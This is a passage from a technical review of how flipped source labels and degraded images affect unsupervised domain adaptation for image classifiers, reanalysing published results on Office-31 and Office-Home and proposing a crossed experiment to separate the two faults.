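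The choice of loss also strongly affects accuracy on real datasets. Ghosh and colleagues trained the same networks with cross-entropy and with mean absolute error, then tested them on clean images from the same domain. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, flipping 60% of the labels lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 58.9% with cross-entropy, but only from 99.2% to 98.0% with mean absolute error. The noisy labels therefore still contained nearly all the information needed, and most of the drop in accuracy under cross-entropy came from how the network used them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 30.8% with cross-entropy and from 78.1% to 53.3% with mean absolute error. Mean absolute error also trains slowly, because its gradients can shrink early.

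Uniform label flips can affect adaptation methods even with unlimited data. These methods minimize a weighted sum of source loss and domain gap. With a symmetric loss, flipping 40% of labels multiplies differences in source loss by 0.587 but doesn't change the domain gap term. This has the same effect as making the weight on the domain gap 1.7 times larger, so a weight that works well on clean data may be too high.

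### Limited data makes the flips costly

Flipped labels shrink the expected differences in error between classifiers but not the chance variation in a small sample, so a worse classifier is more likely to look better by luck. Ghosh and colleagues quantify this for learners that minimize a symmetric loss. If training on clean data guarantees an error within ε of the best achievable, training on noisy data guarantees an error within ε/(1 − ρK/(K − 1)) of it, where ρ is the fraction of labels flipped and K is the number of classes.

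With 40% of labels flipped and 31 classes, this allowance is 1.7 times larger. If ε shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, as in standard worst-case bounds, restoring the original guarantee takes about 2.9 times as many examples. With 80% of labels flipped and 65 classes, it takes about 28 times as many. These are again upper bounds, so they describe how much the guarantee weakens and do not predict how far accuracy falls.

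### How networks memorise wrong labels

Networks with millions of weights can fit wrong labels one by one, which researchers call memorisation. They usually fit the correctly labelled examples first. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after randomising between 20% and 80% of the labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, and fell as they fitted the rest.

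Networks learn from correctly labelled examples first because of how training adjusts the weights. Each step moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the total loss, and *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) describes an early phase in which correctly labelled examples dominate this direction. Suppose 40% of mug photographs have their labels flipped uniformly at random to other classes. The 60% with the right label all strengthen the same link, for instance between handles and the label "mug". The wrong labels are spread over 30 other classes, so they pull the weights only weakly towards each one.

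Once the network fits the correctly labelled mugs, they contribute little to the loss, and the wrongly labelled ones account for most of it. A handle doesn't distinguish a mug labelled "stapler" from the other mugs, so to fit that label the network has to use details of that particular photograph. *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* (2019) gives examples of this, found by mapping the image regions that influence a prediction. For an image of candles wrongly labelled "lobster", the network relied on the whole lamp instead of the candles. For a bridge labelled "dock", it ignored part of the bridge.

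*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that training passes through these two stages for a simplified case, a two-layer network that separates two classes. Each input consists of a signal that determines the class and a patch of random noise. At the end of the first stage, the network classifies every training example by its true class, including the wrongly labelled ones. In the second stage, it fits a fixed share of the wrong labels by using those examples' noise patches. Its test error is then at least half the flip rate, or at least 20% when 40% of the labels in each class are flipped.

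However, the test inputs in this proof reuse noise patches from the training set, with some fresh noise added. The proof therefore applies when memorised details reappear in new data. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) lists other theoretical settings in which memorising wrong labels hardly affects test error. It also notes that networks trained on noisy labels still learn useful features, especially in their early layers.

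### Why memorised details can do more harm after a domain shift

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, study nuisance features, which have no bearing on the class but let a network tell individual examples apart. A network that memorises wrong labels gives weight to many of these features. Features that are harmless on new source images can still mislead the classifier on target images.

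Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 0.05 to each of 100 nuisance features that vary independently around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. On source images, their total contribution to the score is usually within about 0.5 of zero, because positive and negative values mostly cancel. If the target domain shifts every feature by 0.3 in the direction that lowers the score, the total falls by 1.5, which is enough to reverse a correct decision with a score of 1.

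Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers, in which the guaranteed minimum probability of error rises with the number of nuisance features the classifier uses. This holds if the classifier gives each of these features at least a minimum weight, the shift goes against those weights on average, and the original decisions are not too clear-cut. A shift unrelated to the weights would do less damage.

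They also trained more than 400 networks on satellite images, after linking land-use class to geographic region in the data and flipping labels with probability 0.5. Among the networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher accuracy on the original distribution had lower accuracy on the shifted one. The two accuracies rose together when the labels were clean and, less closely, when training on noisy labels stopped before the networks had fitted them all. The reversal in this experiment therefore required both flipped labels and networks that fitted all of them.

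Label noise can also make a network rely more on features that predict the class only in the source, such as a typical background. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, explain this by counting how many examples a classifier has to memorise. Suppose there are two classes and 1,000 training images, and the background matches the true class in 99% of them. With clean labels, a classifier based on the object's shape has nothing to memorise, while one based on the background has to memorise 10 exceptions. If 40% of the labels are flipped, the shape classifier has to memorise 400 examples and the background classifier 402. Shape's advantage shrinks from 10 examples to 2, and if the background is easier to learn, the network may use it instead.

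Studies disagree about whether more data helps when some labels are wrong. In Qiao and Low's simulation, more data lowers all test errors despite the label noise. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear experiment, more data raises accuracy on the original distribution but lowers it on the shifted one, because there are also more wrong labels to memorise. The results probably differ because Qiao and Low change only how common each combination of object and background is, whereas Sanyal and colleagues shift the nuisance features themselves. On Office-31, ResNet-50 loses more accuracy when the source domain is smaller, which fits Qiao and Low's result better, although the source domains also differ in other ways.

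The evidence from real photographs is mixed. On Waterbirds, where bird type is linked to background, Qiao and Low found that 10% label noise cut ordinary training's accuracy on the worst-affected group from 86.7% to 61.4%. IRM and V-REx, which penalize features whose link to the class varies between training domains, reached only 58.8% and 59.2%, though they should have done better than ordinary training if reliance on backgrounds were the main problem. On Office-Home with 10% noise, they scored 61.2% and 60.6%, against 62.2% for ordinary training. Qiao and Low suggest that starting from a pretrained network shortens training, leaving less time for memorisation.

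### A class with 16 photographs

When 40% of the labels in the small DSLR domain are flipped uniformly at random, about 10 of the 16 stapler images keep their label, and the other 6 get labels scattered over the 30 other classes. The chance that any wrong label is more common than "stapler" among the 16 images is below one in a thousand. A method that learned only the most common label for each kind of object would almost always learn the right one.

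A network that fits every label also learns the 6 wrong ones in each class. Across the whole domain, it has to memorise about 200 wrong labels out of 498, with only about 10 useful examples per class to counteract them. Part of the accuracy loss would remain even without the wrongly labelled photographs, because deleting them would shrink the source from 16 images per class to about 10.

DSLR and Webcam contain images of the same objects, so a network that memorises a wrong label from the appearance of one particular stapler may repeat the mistake on the webcam images. This matches the theoretical case in which training details recur in the test data. It may contribute to ResNet-50's large accuracy loss from DSLR to Webcam, but no published experiment isolates this effect.

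But if all the wrong labels for staplers name one similar class, such as "tape dispenser", they can outnumber the right labels by chance, even at a noise rate of 40%.

| Flips | Most common wrong label, on average | Chance that it outnumbers the true label, 16 images | Same, 91 images (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% uniform | 1.3% | under 0.1% | practically zero |
| 40% to one class | 40% | 14% | 3% |
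| 50% to one class | 50% | 40% | 50% |

The value for 16 images is lower in the last row only because 16 images can split eight to eight, which happens in another 20% of cases. At 40% label noise, about four of the 31 DSLR classes would have a wrong majority, compared with about one in Amazon.

When wrong labels in each class all flip to a single other class, more data solves the problem at a flip rate of 40% but not above 50%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, for flips that depend on the class, the best classifier on clean labels is also the best on noisy ones if each class keeps its true label more often than it gets any single wrong one. The proof also requires a loss with suitable bounds and a best classifier that makes no errors on clean data. With 31 classes, uniform flips meet the label condition at rates up to 96.8%, while flips to a single class meet it only below 50%.

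Flip rates can also vary between images of the same class. *Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization* (2011) gives a two-class example in which every flip rate is below 50%, but the noise still changes which classifier is best. This happens because even the best classifier makes some errors on clean data. Human labelling mistakes are often uneven in this way, and *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that networks memorise them more easily than artificial flips at the same rate.

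### Finding features that keep their meaning across domains

Some adaptation methods use source labels to choose features, so wrong labels can lead them to choose poor ones before they train a final classifier. In *Label-Noise Robust Domain Adaptation*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2020) examine methods that look for features whose distribution within each class is the same in both domains. Mugs, for example, should have similar features in shop and webcam photographs.

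Checking this directly would require target labels, so the methods instead mix the source classes in adjustable proportions and search for features and proportions that make the mixture resemble the unlabelled target. The resulting proportions estimate how common each class is in the target.

Suppose half of the source images are mugs and half are staplers, and 40% of the labels in each class flip to the other. The images labelled "mug" are then 60% mugs and 40% staplers, and the images labelled "stapler" are the reverse. If 55% of the target images are mugs, the source mixture that matches them is 75% images labelled "mug" and 25% images labelled "stapler", since 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. A method that relies on this match therefore estimates that 75% of the target images are mugs. Using such wrong proportions to match the domains during training can also distort the features.

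Yu and colleagues prove that, with two classes, the estimate is right only if the errors in the two directions balance. In the example, this happens when exactly half of the target images are mugs. The problem does not arise under covariate shift, where the mix of images differs between domains but a given image has the same class probabilities in both. Matching the images then needs no labels, so the flips affect only the classifier.

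Yu and colleagues also prove that an existing method called conditional invariant components (CIC) finds the right features even from noisy labels, given unlimited data and mild conditions on the noise. This result limits their own argument, but the right features are harder to find when data is scarce, because the noisy classes resemble each other more than the true classes do.

Their correction, DCIC, relies on a noise matrix M. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i has the label j. The method has three parts:

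1. It estimates M from the noisy data with an existing technique.
2. It uses the inverse of M to weight the source images so that their mixture has the same composition as a correctly labelled one. Training then adjusts the features and the estimated class proportions to reduce the difference between the average features of the weighted source and the target.
3. It multiplies the classifier's predicted class probabilities by M before comparing them with the given labels. This step, called forward correction, lets the classifier predict the true class without a penalty for the expected share of wrong labels.

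In the example with 55% mugs, weighting the images labelled "mug" by 1.5 and those labelled "stapler" by 0.5 gives the right mixture. If 90% of the target images were mugs, the weights would be 5 and −3. Such large opposite weights magnify random variation in a small sample. For 40% uniform flips over 31 classes, the correction is much milder because the inverse magnifies differences between classes by a factor of 1.7 instead of 5.

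Yu and colleagues tested DCIC on two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, and on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections that share five classes. In the VLCS tasks, three collections are the source and the fourth is the target. They flipped source labels to particular classes, such as from one digit to a similar one.

| Task, 40% flips | Source only | DAN | CIC | DCIC | DCIC with estimated matrix |
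|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 58.1 | 59.3 | 65.4 | 69.9 | 68.5 |
| USPS to MNIST | 61.0 | 64.7 | 63.4 | 68.8 | 66.8 |
| VLCS, target Caltech | 85.9 | 87.7 | 86.8 | 91.6 | 87.3 |
| VLCS, target Pascal VOC | 62.1 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 63.4 |
| VLCS, target SUN | 59.4 | 59.5 | 60.4 | 61.8 | 58.9 |
| VLCS, target LabelMe | 49.3 | 51.1 | 51.8 | 52.5 | 51.6 |

The values are target accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs. All methods use forward correction, and all columns except the last use the true noise matrix, which is unknown in practice. DCIC beats the best alternative by 0.7 to 4.6 points with the true matrix and by 1.2 to 4.3 points when every method uses an estimated one.

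In these tests, correcting the classifier improves accuracy more than correcting the feature matching. Adding forward correction to the classifier raises CIC's accuracy by an average of 6.0 points over the six tasks. Replacing CIC with DCIC, which also corrects the feature matching, adds another 3.1 points. The digit tasks favour DCIC because Yu and colleagues deliberately gave the two collections different class proportions. The tests include no results with clean labels, so they do not show how much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels DCIC recovers.

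*Transfer Learning with Label Noise* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, tests uniform flips on the task of locating a phone indoors from WiFi signals, with source and target signals recorded at different times. With 40% of the source labels flipped, DCIC placed between 70.8% and 79.3% of the test examples within three metres of their true location, 1.7 to 6.4 percentage points more than CIC.

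Wrong class proportions probably explain little of the loss that DANN and DAN suffer on Office-31 and Office-Home, because neither method estimates them.

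## What do corrupted images do, alone and together with wrong labels?

Degrading a given share of the source images usually lowers target accuracy much less than mislabeling the same share. Han and colleagues attribute the loss from degraded images to a wider gap between the source and target domains, but that explanation works only if the damage makes the source look less like the target. The published results do not show whether the loss from both faults together equals the sum of the separate losses.

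### When degraded images widen the gap

Han and colleagues state a theorem about a source distribution Q that feature noise turns into R, while the target distribution P stays the same. If the noise is "harmful" and independent of both distributions, the gap between R and P is at least as large as the gap between Q and P. Their proof sketch defines the gap through a classifier that guesses which domain an image comes from:

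d(Q, P) = 2 × (1 − s)

Here s is the lowest sum of two error rates that a classifier can achieve: the share of source images it assigns to the target and the share of target images it assigns to the source. The gap ranges from 0 when no classifier beats guessing (s = 1) to 2 when a classifier can separate the domains perfectly (s = 0). According to the sketch, harmful noise lowers s and so widens the gap.

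The paper does not define "harmful". If it means the noise makes the domains easier to tell apart, the theorem only restates its assumption. If it means the images lose detail, the theorem is false. For example, if the domains differ only in the fraction of images that are blurred, a in the source and b in the target, the gap between them is 2 × |a − b|, which shrinks as a rises toward b.

| Blurred share of the target | Gap, sharp source | Gap, 40% of the source blurred |
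|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Blurring 40% of the source images widens the gap between source and target only if less than 20% of the target images are blurred. Many real targets would not meet that condition. *Towards Corruption-Agnostic Robust Domain Adaptation* (2021) lists noise and blur among the unpredictable faults of web images. *Towards Better Robustness against Common Corruptions for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) treats corrupted target images as a practical problem for autonomous cars.

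When noise affects 40% of the source images, R is a mixture of 60% intact and 40% degraded images. Any classifier's error rate on the mixture is the weighted average of its error rates on the two parts. By the definition of the gap, the gap for the mixture is therefore at most 0.6 times the gap for intact images plus 0.4 times the gap for degraded ones. So noise can widen the gap only if the degraded images are further from the target than the intact images are.

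The gap also cannot exceed 2. A flexible classifier can probably tell most studio product shots from webcam photographs, so the gap between Amazon and Webcam may be close to 2 even without added noise. If so, noise could widen it only slightly, and a large loss of accuracy would need another explanation.

Han and colleagues report target accuracies but do not measure the gap with and without noise, so their experiments test the theorem only indirectly. The next table shows how many points of accuracy each undefended method loses on Office-31 when 40% of the source images are degraded. A minus sign marks a gain.

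| Task | ResNet-50 | DANN | MDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon to Webcam | −1.8 | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Amazon to DSLR | −4.1 | 10.7 | 5.5 |
| Webcam to Amazon | 5.6 | 13.3 | 5.4 |
| Webcam to DSLR | 4.8 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| DSLR to Amazon | 7.5 | 14.1 | 3.7 |
| DSLR to Webcam | 9.5 | 12.3 | 1.8 |

Whether ResNet-50's gains conflict with the theorem depends partly on which clean result they are measured against. The 4.1-point gain on the Amazon-to-DSLR task becomes an 8.1-point loss against the later clean figure of 81.1%. A closer match between blurred product shots and noisy webcam pictures does not seem to explain the gains, because they are smaller for Webcam than for the sharper DSLR photographs.

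DANN's accuracy losses fit the theorem better, because DANN aligns the target with every degraded image. But this alignment cannot fully explain them, because ADDA, which also uses a domain discriminator, averages 77.0% under the same corruption in Shu and colleagues' results, 7.4 points more than DANN.

### A subset of the source as a bridge

The remedy that Han and colleagues propose is called proxy margin discrepancy, and it forms part of their defence RDA. It chooses a better-behaved subset of the source, the proxy, and replaces the direct gap between source and target with a sum:

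gap from source to proxy + gap from proxy to target

Both gaps are margin disparity discrepancies, the measure that MDD uses. Training works as follows:

1. A separate filter removes source images whose labels look wrong.
2. Each training step draws a batch of the remaining source images and a batch of target images.
3. The main classifier computes its loss on each source image. The images with the lowest losses become the proxy for that step.
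4. The second classifier adjusts to widen the gaps, and the feature extractor adjusts to narrow them.
5. The proxy's share of the batch starts near zero and grows with the number of steps, up to a limit that depends on the noise rate.

The starting share is low because the network is unstable early in training, when its losses are a poor guide to which images are sound. But a small proxy has more sampling error, and this error counts twice in the paper's bound on the difference between the gaps measured on a sample and the true gaps, because the proxy appears in both gaps.

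For a fixed main classifier, the margin disparity discrepancy obeys a triangle inequality, so the sum of the source-to-proxy and proxy-to-target discrepancies is never smaller than the direct source-to-target discrepancy. The two are equal when the proxy is the whole source. Any benefit must therefore come from how using the sum affects training, for instance by keeping the worst images out of the comparison with the target.

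Classification loss also determines which images enter the proxy, regardless of how sharp they are or how closely they resemble the target. The proxy can therefore include a blurred image of a mug that the classifier recognises easily and leave out a sharp image of an unusual mug.

The proxy's measured benefit is small. On Office-31 with 40% mixed corruption, RDA averages 86.4% accuracy. Removing the proxy lowers this to 85.2%, while removing the filter for wrong labels lowers it to 81.8%. With 40% feature corruption alone, where the filter should have little to remove, RDA scores 87.2% and MDD scores 85.8%.

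Even that 1.4-point advantage may have little to do with noise. On the Amazon-to-Webcam task, RDA leads MDD by 2.2 points when 40% of the source images are degraded, but it also leads by 1.4 points when none are (95.9% against 94.5%). MDD's clean result, however, comes from another paper.

### Keep the degraded images or delete them?

Han and colleagues also ran RDA on Office-31 with and without the degraded images. At 40% feature corruption, average accuracy was 87.2% when the images were kept and 85.4% when they were deleted.

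| Task | Keep | Delete | Benefit of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon to Webcam | 95.1 | 90.1 | 5.0 |
| DSLR to Webcam | 97.8 | 92.7 | 5.1 |
| Amazon to DSLR | 89.4 | 89.9 | −0.5 |
| Webcam to DSLR | 99.8 | 98.6 | 1.2 |
| Webcam to Amazon | 68.4 | 71.5 | −3.1 |
| DSLR to Amazon | 72.4 | 69.5 | 2.9 |

Almost all of the average benefit comes from the two tasks with Webcam as the target. With Amazon as the source, the degraded images raise accuracy by five points on the webcam photographs but don't raise it on the DSLR photographs. We would expect this if blur and pixel noise make the source more like a noisy target, which is the case where the theorem fails.

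Deleting the corrupted data also shrinks the source by 40%, which could explain part of the benefit of keeping it. This is probably not the main reason, because the benefit is not smallest for the largest source. It averages 4.0 points for DSLR, the smallest domain, −1.0 for Webcam, the middle one, and 2.3 for Amazon, the largest.

The evidence is still limited. If results vary as much as in Xie and colleagues' repeated DANN runs, a five-point difference between two single runs would be about two to three standard deviations. Testing on sharp and blurred copies of the same target would be more convincing.

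TCL, which discards degraded images along with wrongly labelled ones, reaches 79.9% accuracy under the same corruption, 7.3 points below RDA. Deleting degraded images explains at most a small part of this difference, because RDA still scores 5.5 points more than TCL when it deletes them too. Han and colleagues nevertheless count TCL's low accuracy as further evidence against deletion.

### From 0% to 80% degraded images

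One series of results covers a wider range of feature noise, on the Amazon-to-Webcam task only:

| Method | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 85.5 | 73.7 | 71.3 | 60.4 | 53.2 | 68.8 |
| TCL | 87.5 | 85.9 | 84.9 | 61.9 | 31.2 | 70.3 |
| RDA | 95.9 | 95.7 | 95.1 | 87.2 | 80.4 | 90.9 |

The averages here are recalculated. Han and colleagues print 57.4, 58.6 and 75.7, which are the sums of the five values divided by six.

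Accuracy losses are small up to 40% but grow much larger at higher rates. RDA loses 0.8 points up to 40% and another 14.7 between 40% and 80%. TCL loses 2.6 and 53.7 points over the same ranges, which leaves it 22 points below the undefended DANN at 80%.

TCL's filter is a likely cause. Shu and colleagues show that the filter selects nearly all the clean images and almost none of the degraded or wrongly labelled ones on this task with 40% mixed corruption. If it worked equally well with 80% of the images degraded, TCL would train on about 560 sharp images, or 18 per class.

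That is not many, but it should be enough for more than 31% accuracy. The intact DSLR domain has only 16 images per class, and ResNet-50 trained on it classifies 62.5% of the Amazon photographs correctly. Perhaps the filter fails when four out of five images are degraded, because the network then learns mostly from those images and a low loss may no longer distinguish the sharp ones. No published result shows which images TCL selected at 80%.

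The series also leaves out MDD, which RDA builds on, so it shows that RDA withstands heavy feature noise better than DANN and TCL, but not how much of that advantage comes from the proxy.

Wang and colleagues are among the few to report both clean and corrupted results for the same method in one paper. Their defence, DualCAN, repairs faulty examples instead of discarding them and averages 89.8% accuracy on intact Office-31. With 40% of the images degraded, its six task results average 89.2% (the paper prints 89.4%), a loss of 0.6 points. Under 40% mixed corruption, turning off image repair lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, while turning off label repair lowered it by 8.3.

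### Both faults on Office-Home

Researchers have published Office-Home results for two levels of mixed corruption, 40% (20% wrong labels and 20% corrupted images) and 160% (80% of each).

| Method | Clean | 40% mixed | 160% mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 11.2 |
| DANN | 57.6 | 47.6 | 11.3 |
| MDD | 68.1 | 56.0 | 13.7 |
| TCL | – | 56.6 | 22.0 |
| RDA | – | 64.4 | 25.4 |
| DualCAN | 73.7 | – | 40.6 |

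The results for 40% come from Shu and colleagues, except those for MDD and RDA, which come from Han and colleagues. Wang and colleagues published the results for 160%. Random guessing among 65 classes would give 1.5% accuracy.

At 160%, the choice among undefended methods hardly matters. MDD's lead over ResNet-50 shrinks from 8.4 points to 2.5. TCL and RDA keep an advantage, but each is less than half as accurate as it was at 40%.

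DualCAN beats RDA on all twelve tasks, by 12.9 to 24.7 points. It reaches 59.0% accuracy from Real-World to Product but only 30.6% from Clipart to Art. Its average accuracy is still 33.1 points lower than with the intact source.

These results cannot show whether wrong labels or corrupted images do more damage, because both rates rise together from 20% to 80%. Separating the two effects would require testing the same methods on Office-Home with 80% wrong labels and intact images. Published results for label noise alone stop at 60%, where Li and colleagues report accuracies of 36.9% for MDD and 46.1% for RDA. The further drop to 13.7% and 25.4% with both faults could come from the additional wrong labels, the corrupted images or both.

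### Do the two faults reinforce each other?

Wrong labels and corrupted images together could lower accuracy by less than the sum of their separate losses. Blurring an image that already has a wrong label may do little further harm, and at 160% mixed corruption, 64% of the images have both faults. Accuracy also cannot fall much below random guessing, so two large losses cannot add up in full.

The two kinds of corruption could plausibly reinforce each other, because degraded images could make wrong labels easier to memorise. Salt-and-pepper noise gives each image its own pattern, which a network could use to recognise one wrongly labelled photo of a stapler. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* presents a theory in which the network fits wrong labels through this kind of class-independent noise. In the paper's control run without flipped labels, the network learns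 mainly from the features that determine the class, so noise in the inputs matters much more when some labels are wrong.

Degraded images can also interfere with defences against wrong labels. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Learning under Hybrid Noise*, object that such defences assume intact inputs. Their own method, which they tested outside domain adaptation, treats the two faults as one problem:

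given inputs = clean inputs + input errors

given labels = clean inputs × Z + label errors

The method searches for all the unknowns at once, including the matrix Z that turns inputs into labels. It favours solutions in which the clean inputs have a simple structure and few examples have label errors. Because the method derives the labels from the reconstructed inputs, a poor reconstruction can also cause it to correct labels wrongly.

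Office-31 allows a rough check that does not depend on the doubtful clean results. If label and feature corruption each lower accuracy in proportion to their noise rates, and the two losses add up, then accuracy under 40% mixed corruption should lie exactly halfway between accuracy under 40% label corruption and accuracy under 40% feature corruption.

| Method | 40% label | 40% feature | Halfway | 40% mixed | Difference |
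|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 47.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 | 59.3 | −0.7 |
| DAN | 55.0 | 74.4 | 64.7 | 63.8 | −0.9 |
| DANN | 57.3 | 69.6 | 63.5 | 66.4 | 2.9 |
| MDD | 71.9 | 85.8 | 78.9 | 81.0 | 2.1 |
| TCL | 76.6 | 79.9 | 78.3 | 81.5 | 3.2 |
| RDA | 83.6 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 1.0 |

Ten of the twelve methods with results for all three conditions score above the halfway value, so there is no sign that the two faults strongly reinforce each other. But this comparison assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the noise rate, and RDA's accuracy in the Amazon-to-Webcam series clearly does not. If the first 20% of noise lowers accuracy less than the second 20%, accuracy under mixed noise can exceed the halfway value even when the faults reinforce each other.

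ResNet-50 loses 16.8 points under 40% mixed corruption, but the result for 20% wrong labels alone in the same set-up is missing, so we can't tell whether the combined loss is larger or smaller than the sum of the separate losses. Suppose that degrading 20% of the images lowers accuracy by 1.8 points by itself. If 20% wrong labels lower it by 10 points, the separate losses add up to 11.8, and the combined loss is 5 points larger. If wrong labels lower it by 18 points, the sum is 19.8, and the combined loss is 3 points smaller.

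Li and colleagues report results on Office-Home with 20% label noise. Comparing them with the results for 40% mixed corruption should show how much also degrading 20% of the images lowers accuracy.

| Method | 20% label noise | 40% mixed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 55.8 | 48.5 | −7.3 |
| RDA | 65.8 | 64.4 | −1.4 |
| DANN | 47.8 | 47.6 | −0.2 |
| MDD | 51.3 | 56.0 | 4.7 |
| ADDA | 41.7 | 49.3 | 7.6 |
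| TCL | 47.0 | 56.6 | 9.6 |

Compared directly, the two columns show DAN losing 7.3 points when images are blurred and TCL gaining 9.6. The columns come from different papers, so these opposite results almost certainly reflect differences between the experiments. Such differences can outweigh a doubling of the noise. For example, Zhi and colleagues report 53.5% for MDD at 40% label noise, more than Li and colleagues report at 20%. The comparison for RDA is also flawed because Li and colleagues removed RDA's component for feature noise in the tests with label noise alone.

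RSLR and GearNet allow a fairer comparison, because Li and colleagues appear to have run both conditions themselves. RSLR, their own defence, corrects wrong source labels. On the nine tasks with results for both conditions, it averages 70.7% accuracy with 20% wrong labels and 66.0% when 20% of the images are degraded as well, with a drop on every task. GearNet's average falls only from 57.8% to 57.1%.

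When a fifth of the labels are already wrong, degrading a fifth of the images lowers RSLR's accuracy by 4.7 points and GearNet's by 0.7. Li and colleagues did not test feature noise alone, so it is unknown whether the same damage would lower accuracy more or less if the labels were correct.

### The experiment that would settle it

A crossed experiment varies the two faults separately and tests every combination. The smallest version needs four sources made from the same images, one with neither fault, one with wrong labels, one with degraded images and one with both. If A stands for target accuracy, the interaction is:

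A(labels only) + A(images only) − A(neither) − A(both)

A positive result means that the faults reinforce each other, a negative result means that their accuracy losses overlap, and zero means that the losses add up. The code, training schedule, blur severity and pixel-noise density would have to stay the same throughout. Testing several rates of each fault would also show whether the interaction changes as those rates increase.

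Repeated runs are essential because the interaction is calculated from four results, each with its own random variation. If a six-task average on Office-31 has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, as Xie and colleagues' DANN results suggest, an interaction calculated from single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Five runs of each combination would reduce that to about 0.6, enough to detect an interaction of 1.5 points. The smallest version would then take 120 training runs per method (four combinations, six tasks and five runs of each).

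No one appears to have published such an experiment in domain adaptation. *Towards Accurate and Robust Domain Adaptation Under Multiple Noisy Environments* (2023), the journal version of the paper that introduced RDA, adds a third fault, source images that belong to none of the classes. It concludes that the faults have "disparate impacts" on target error, which does not establish how they combine.

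Much of the data needed to test whether the losses from wrong labels and degraded images add up may already exist for the Amazon-to-Webcam task. Accuracies with a clean source, with 40% wrong labels and with 40% degraded images have been published for DANN, TCL and RDA. If the losses add up, 80% mixed corruption, which combines both faults at 40%, should give 47.0% for DANN, 79.4% for TCL and 88.9% for RDA. Wang and colleagues plot accuracy on this task for mixed levels from 0% to 160% but do not give the values behind the curves. Publishing those values would allow a first estimate, though it would rest on single runs and on results from more than one paper.

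The closest published experiment has no domain shift. In *Feature Noise Boosts DNN Generalization under Label Noise*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) combined six levels of Gaussian feature noise with six rates of label noise on the MNIST digits. The amount of feature noise that gave the best accuracy rose with the share of wrong labels, so in this setting noisy images partly protected the network against wrong labels.

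Zeng and colleagues explain the effect with a bound on the difference between a network's error on its training data and its expected error on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most:

√((I + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m)

Here m is the number of training examples and I is the amount of information that the network's weights hold about them. Memorising wrong labels increases the part of I that concerns the labels, while feature noise limits the part that concerns the inputs.

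The protective effect seems to conflict with the idea that pixel noise helps a network memorise wrong labels. How often the noise changes may explain the conflict, because a network can use a noise pattern to identify an image only if the pattern stays the same on every pass. Shu and colleagues describe creating corrupted copies of the datasets, which suggests that their patterns were fixed. A crossed experiment could test both fixed and changing noise.

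## Does adapting to the target domain limit the damage or spread it?

On Office-31, most ways of using unlabelled target images reduce the damage from wrong source labels. On Office-Home, the benefit is less reliable. The target images contain no injected faults, so training on them may correct some of what the model learned from wrong labels. But alignment may also pull target images towards source images with the wrong class. Shu and colleagues suspect this because the classes are mixed up in two-dimensional maps of the features that DAN and DANN learn.

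### DANN compared with no adaptation

Shu and colleagues ran DANN and the source-only ResNet-50 in the same set-up, so comparing them doesn't depend on the doubtful clean results.

| Source data | ResNet-50 | DANN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31, 40% label corruption | 47.5 | 57.3 | +9.8 |
| Office-31, 40% feature corruption | 72.5 | 69.6 | −2.9 |
| Office-31, 40% mixed corruption | 59.3 | 66.4 | +7.1 |
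| Office-Home, 40% mixed corruption | 47.6 | 47.6 | 0.0 |
| Bing-Caltech, real errors | 74.4 | 72.3 | −2.1 |

Under label corruption, DANN is ahead on all six Office-31 tasks, by 3.2 to 14.0 points. Under feature corruption, it is behind on five of them. One of the five is Webcam to DSLR, where it trails by 10.0 points, and these two domains are so similar that aligning them can help little.

The contrast may arise because DANN's discriminator compares images without their class labels. A mug labelled "stapler" still looks like a mug, so aligning target mugs with it does no harm in itself. It becomes harmful if the network has memorised the wrong label and represents that mug like a stapler, because the discriminator has no class information to keep target mugs from being aligned with staplers. Blur and pixel noise directly change what the discriminator compares. But alignment can still raise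 accuracy under feature corruption, where DAN and ADDA beat ResNet-50 by 1.9 and 4.5 points.

The tie on Office-Home comes from gains and losses that cancel out. DANN gains 4.6 to 5.8 points on the three tasks with Clipart as the target, but loses on eight of the other nine, by up to 5.7 points. One possible reason is that the frozen ImageNet layers already suit photographs, so alignment helps more when the target consists of drawings. Under 40% label noise, Zhi and colleagues list DANN ahead of ResNet-50 on all twelve tasks, by 11.8 points on average.

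The advantage on Office-31 is also hard to reproduce. In Xie and colleagues' longer training runs with 40% label noise, DANN is only 0.6 points more accurate than ResNet-50, and DAN is 5.4 points less accurate than ResNet-50.

An experiment with TCL tests more directly whether alignment spreads the damage. TCL normally excludes suspect source examples when training both the classifier and the discriminator. On Office-31 with 40% mixed corruption, including them in the discriminator's training lowers accuracy from 81.5% to 81.0%, while including them in the classifier's training lowers it to 78.4%. Training the classifier on corrupted examples therefore does more harm than aligning the target with them. The half-point loss from alignment is small enough to be chance, and accuracy on the DSLR-to-Amazon task rises by 2.7 points.

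### Making target predictions more certain

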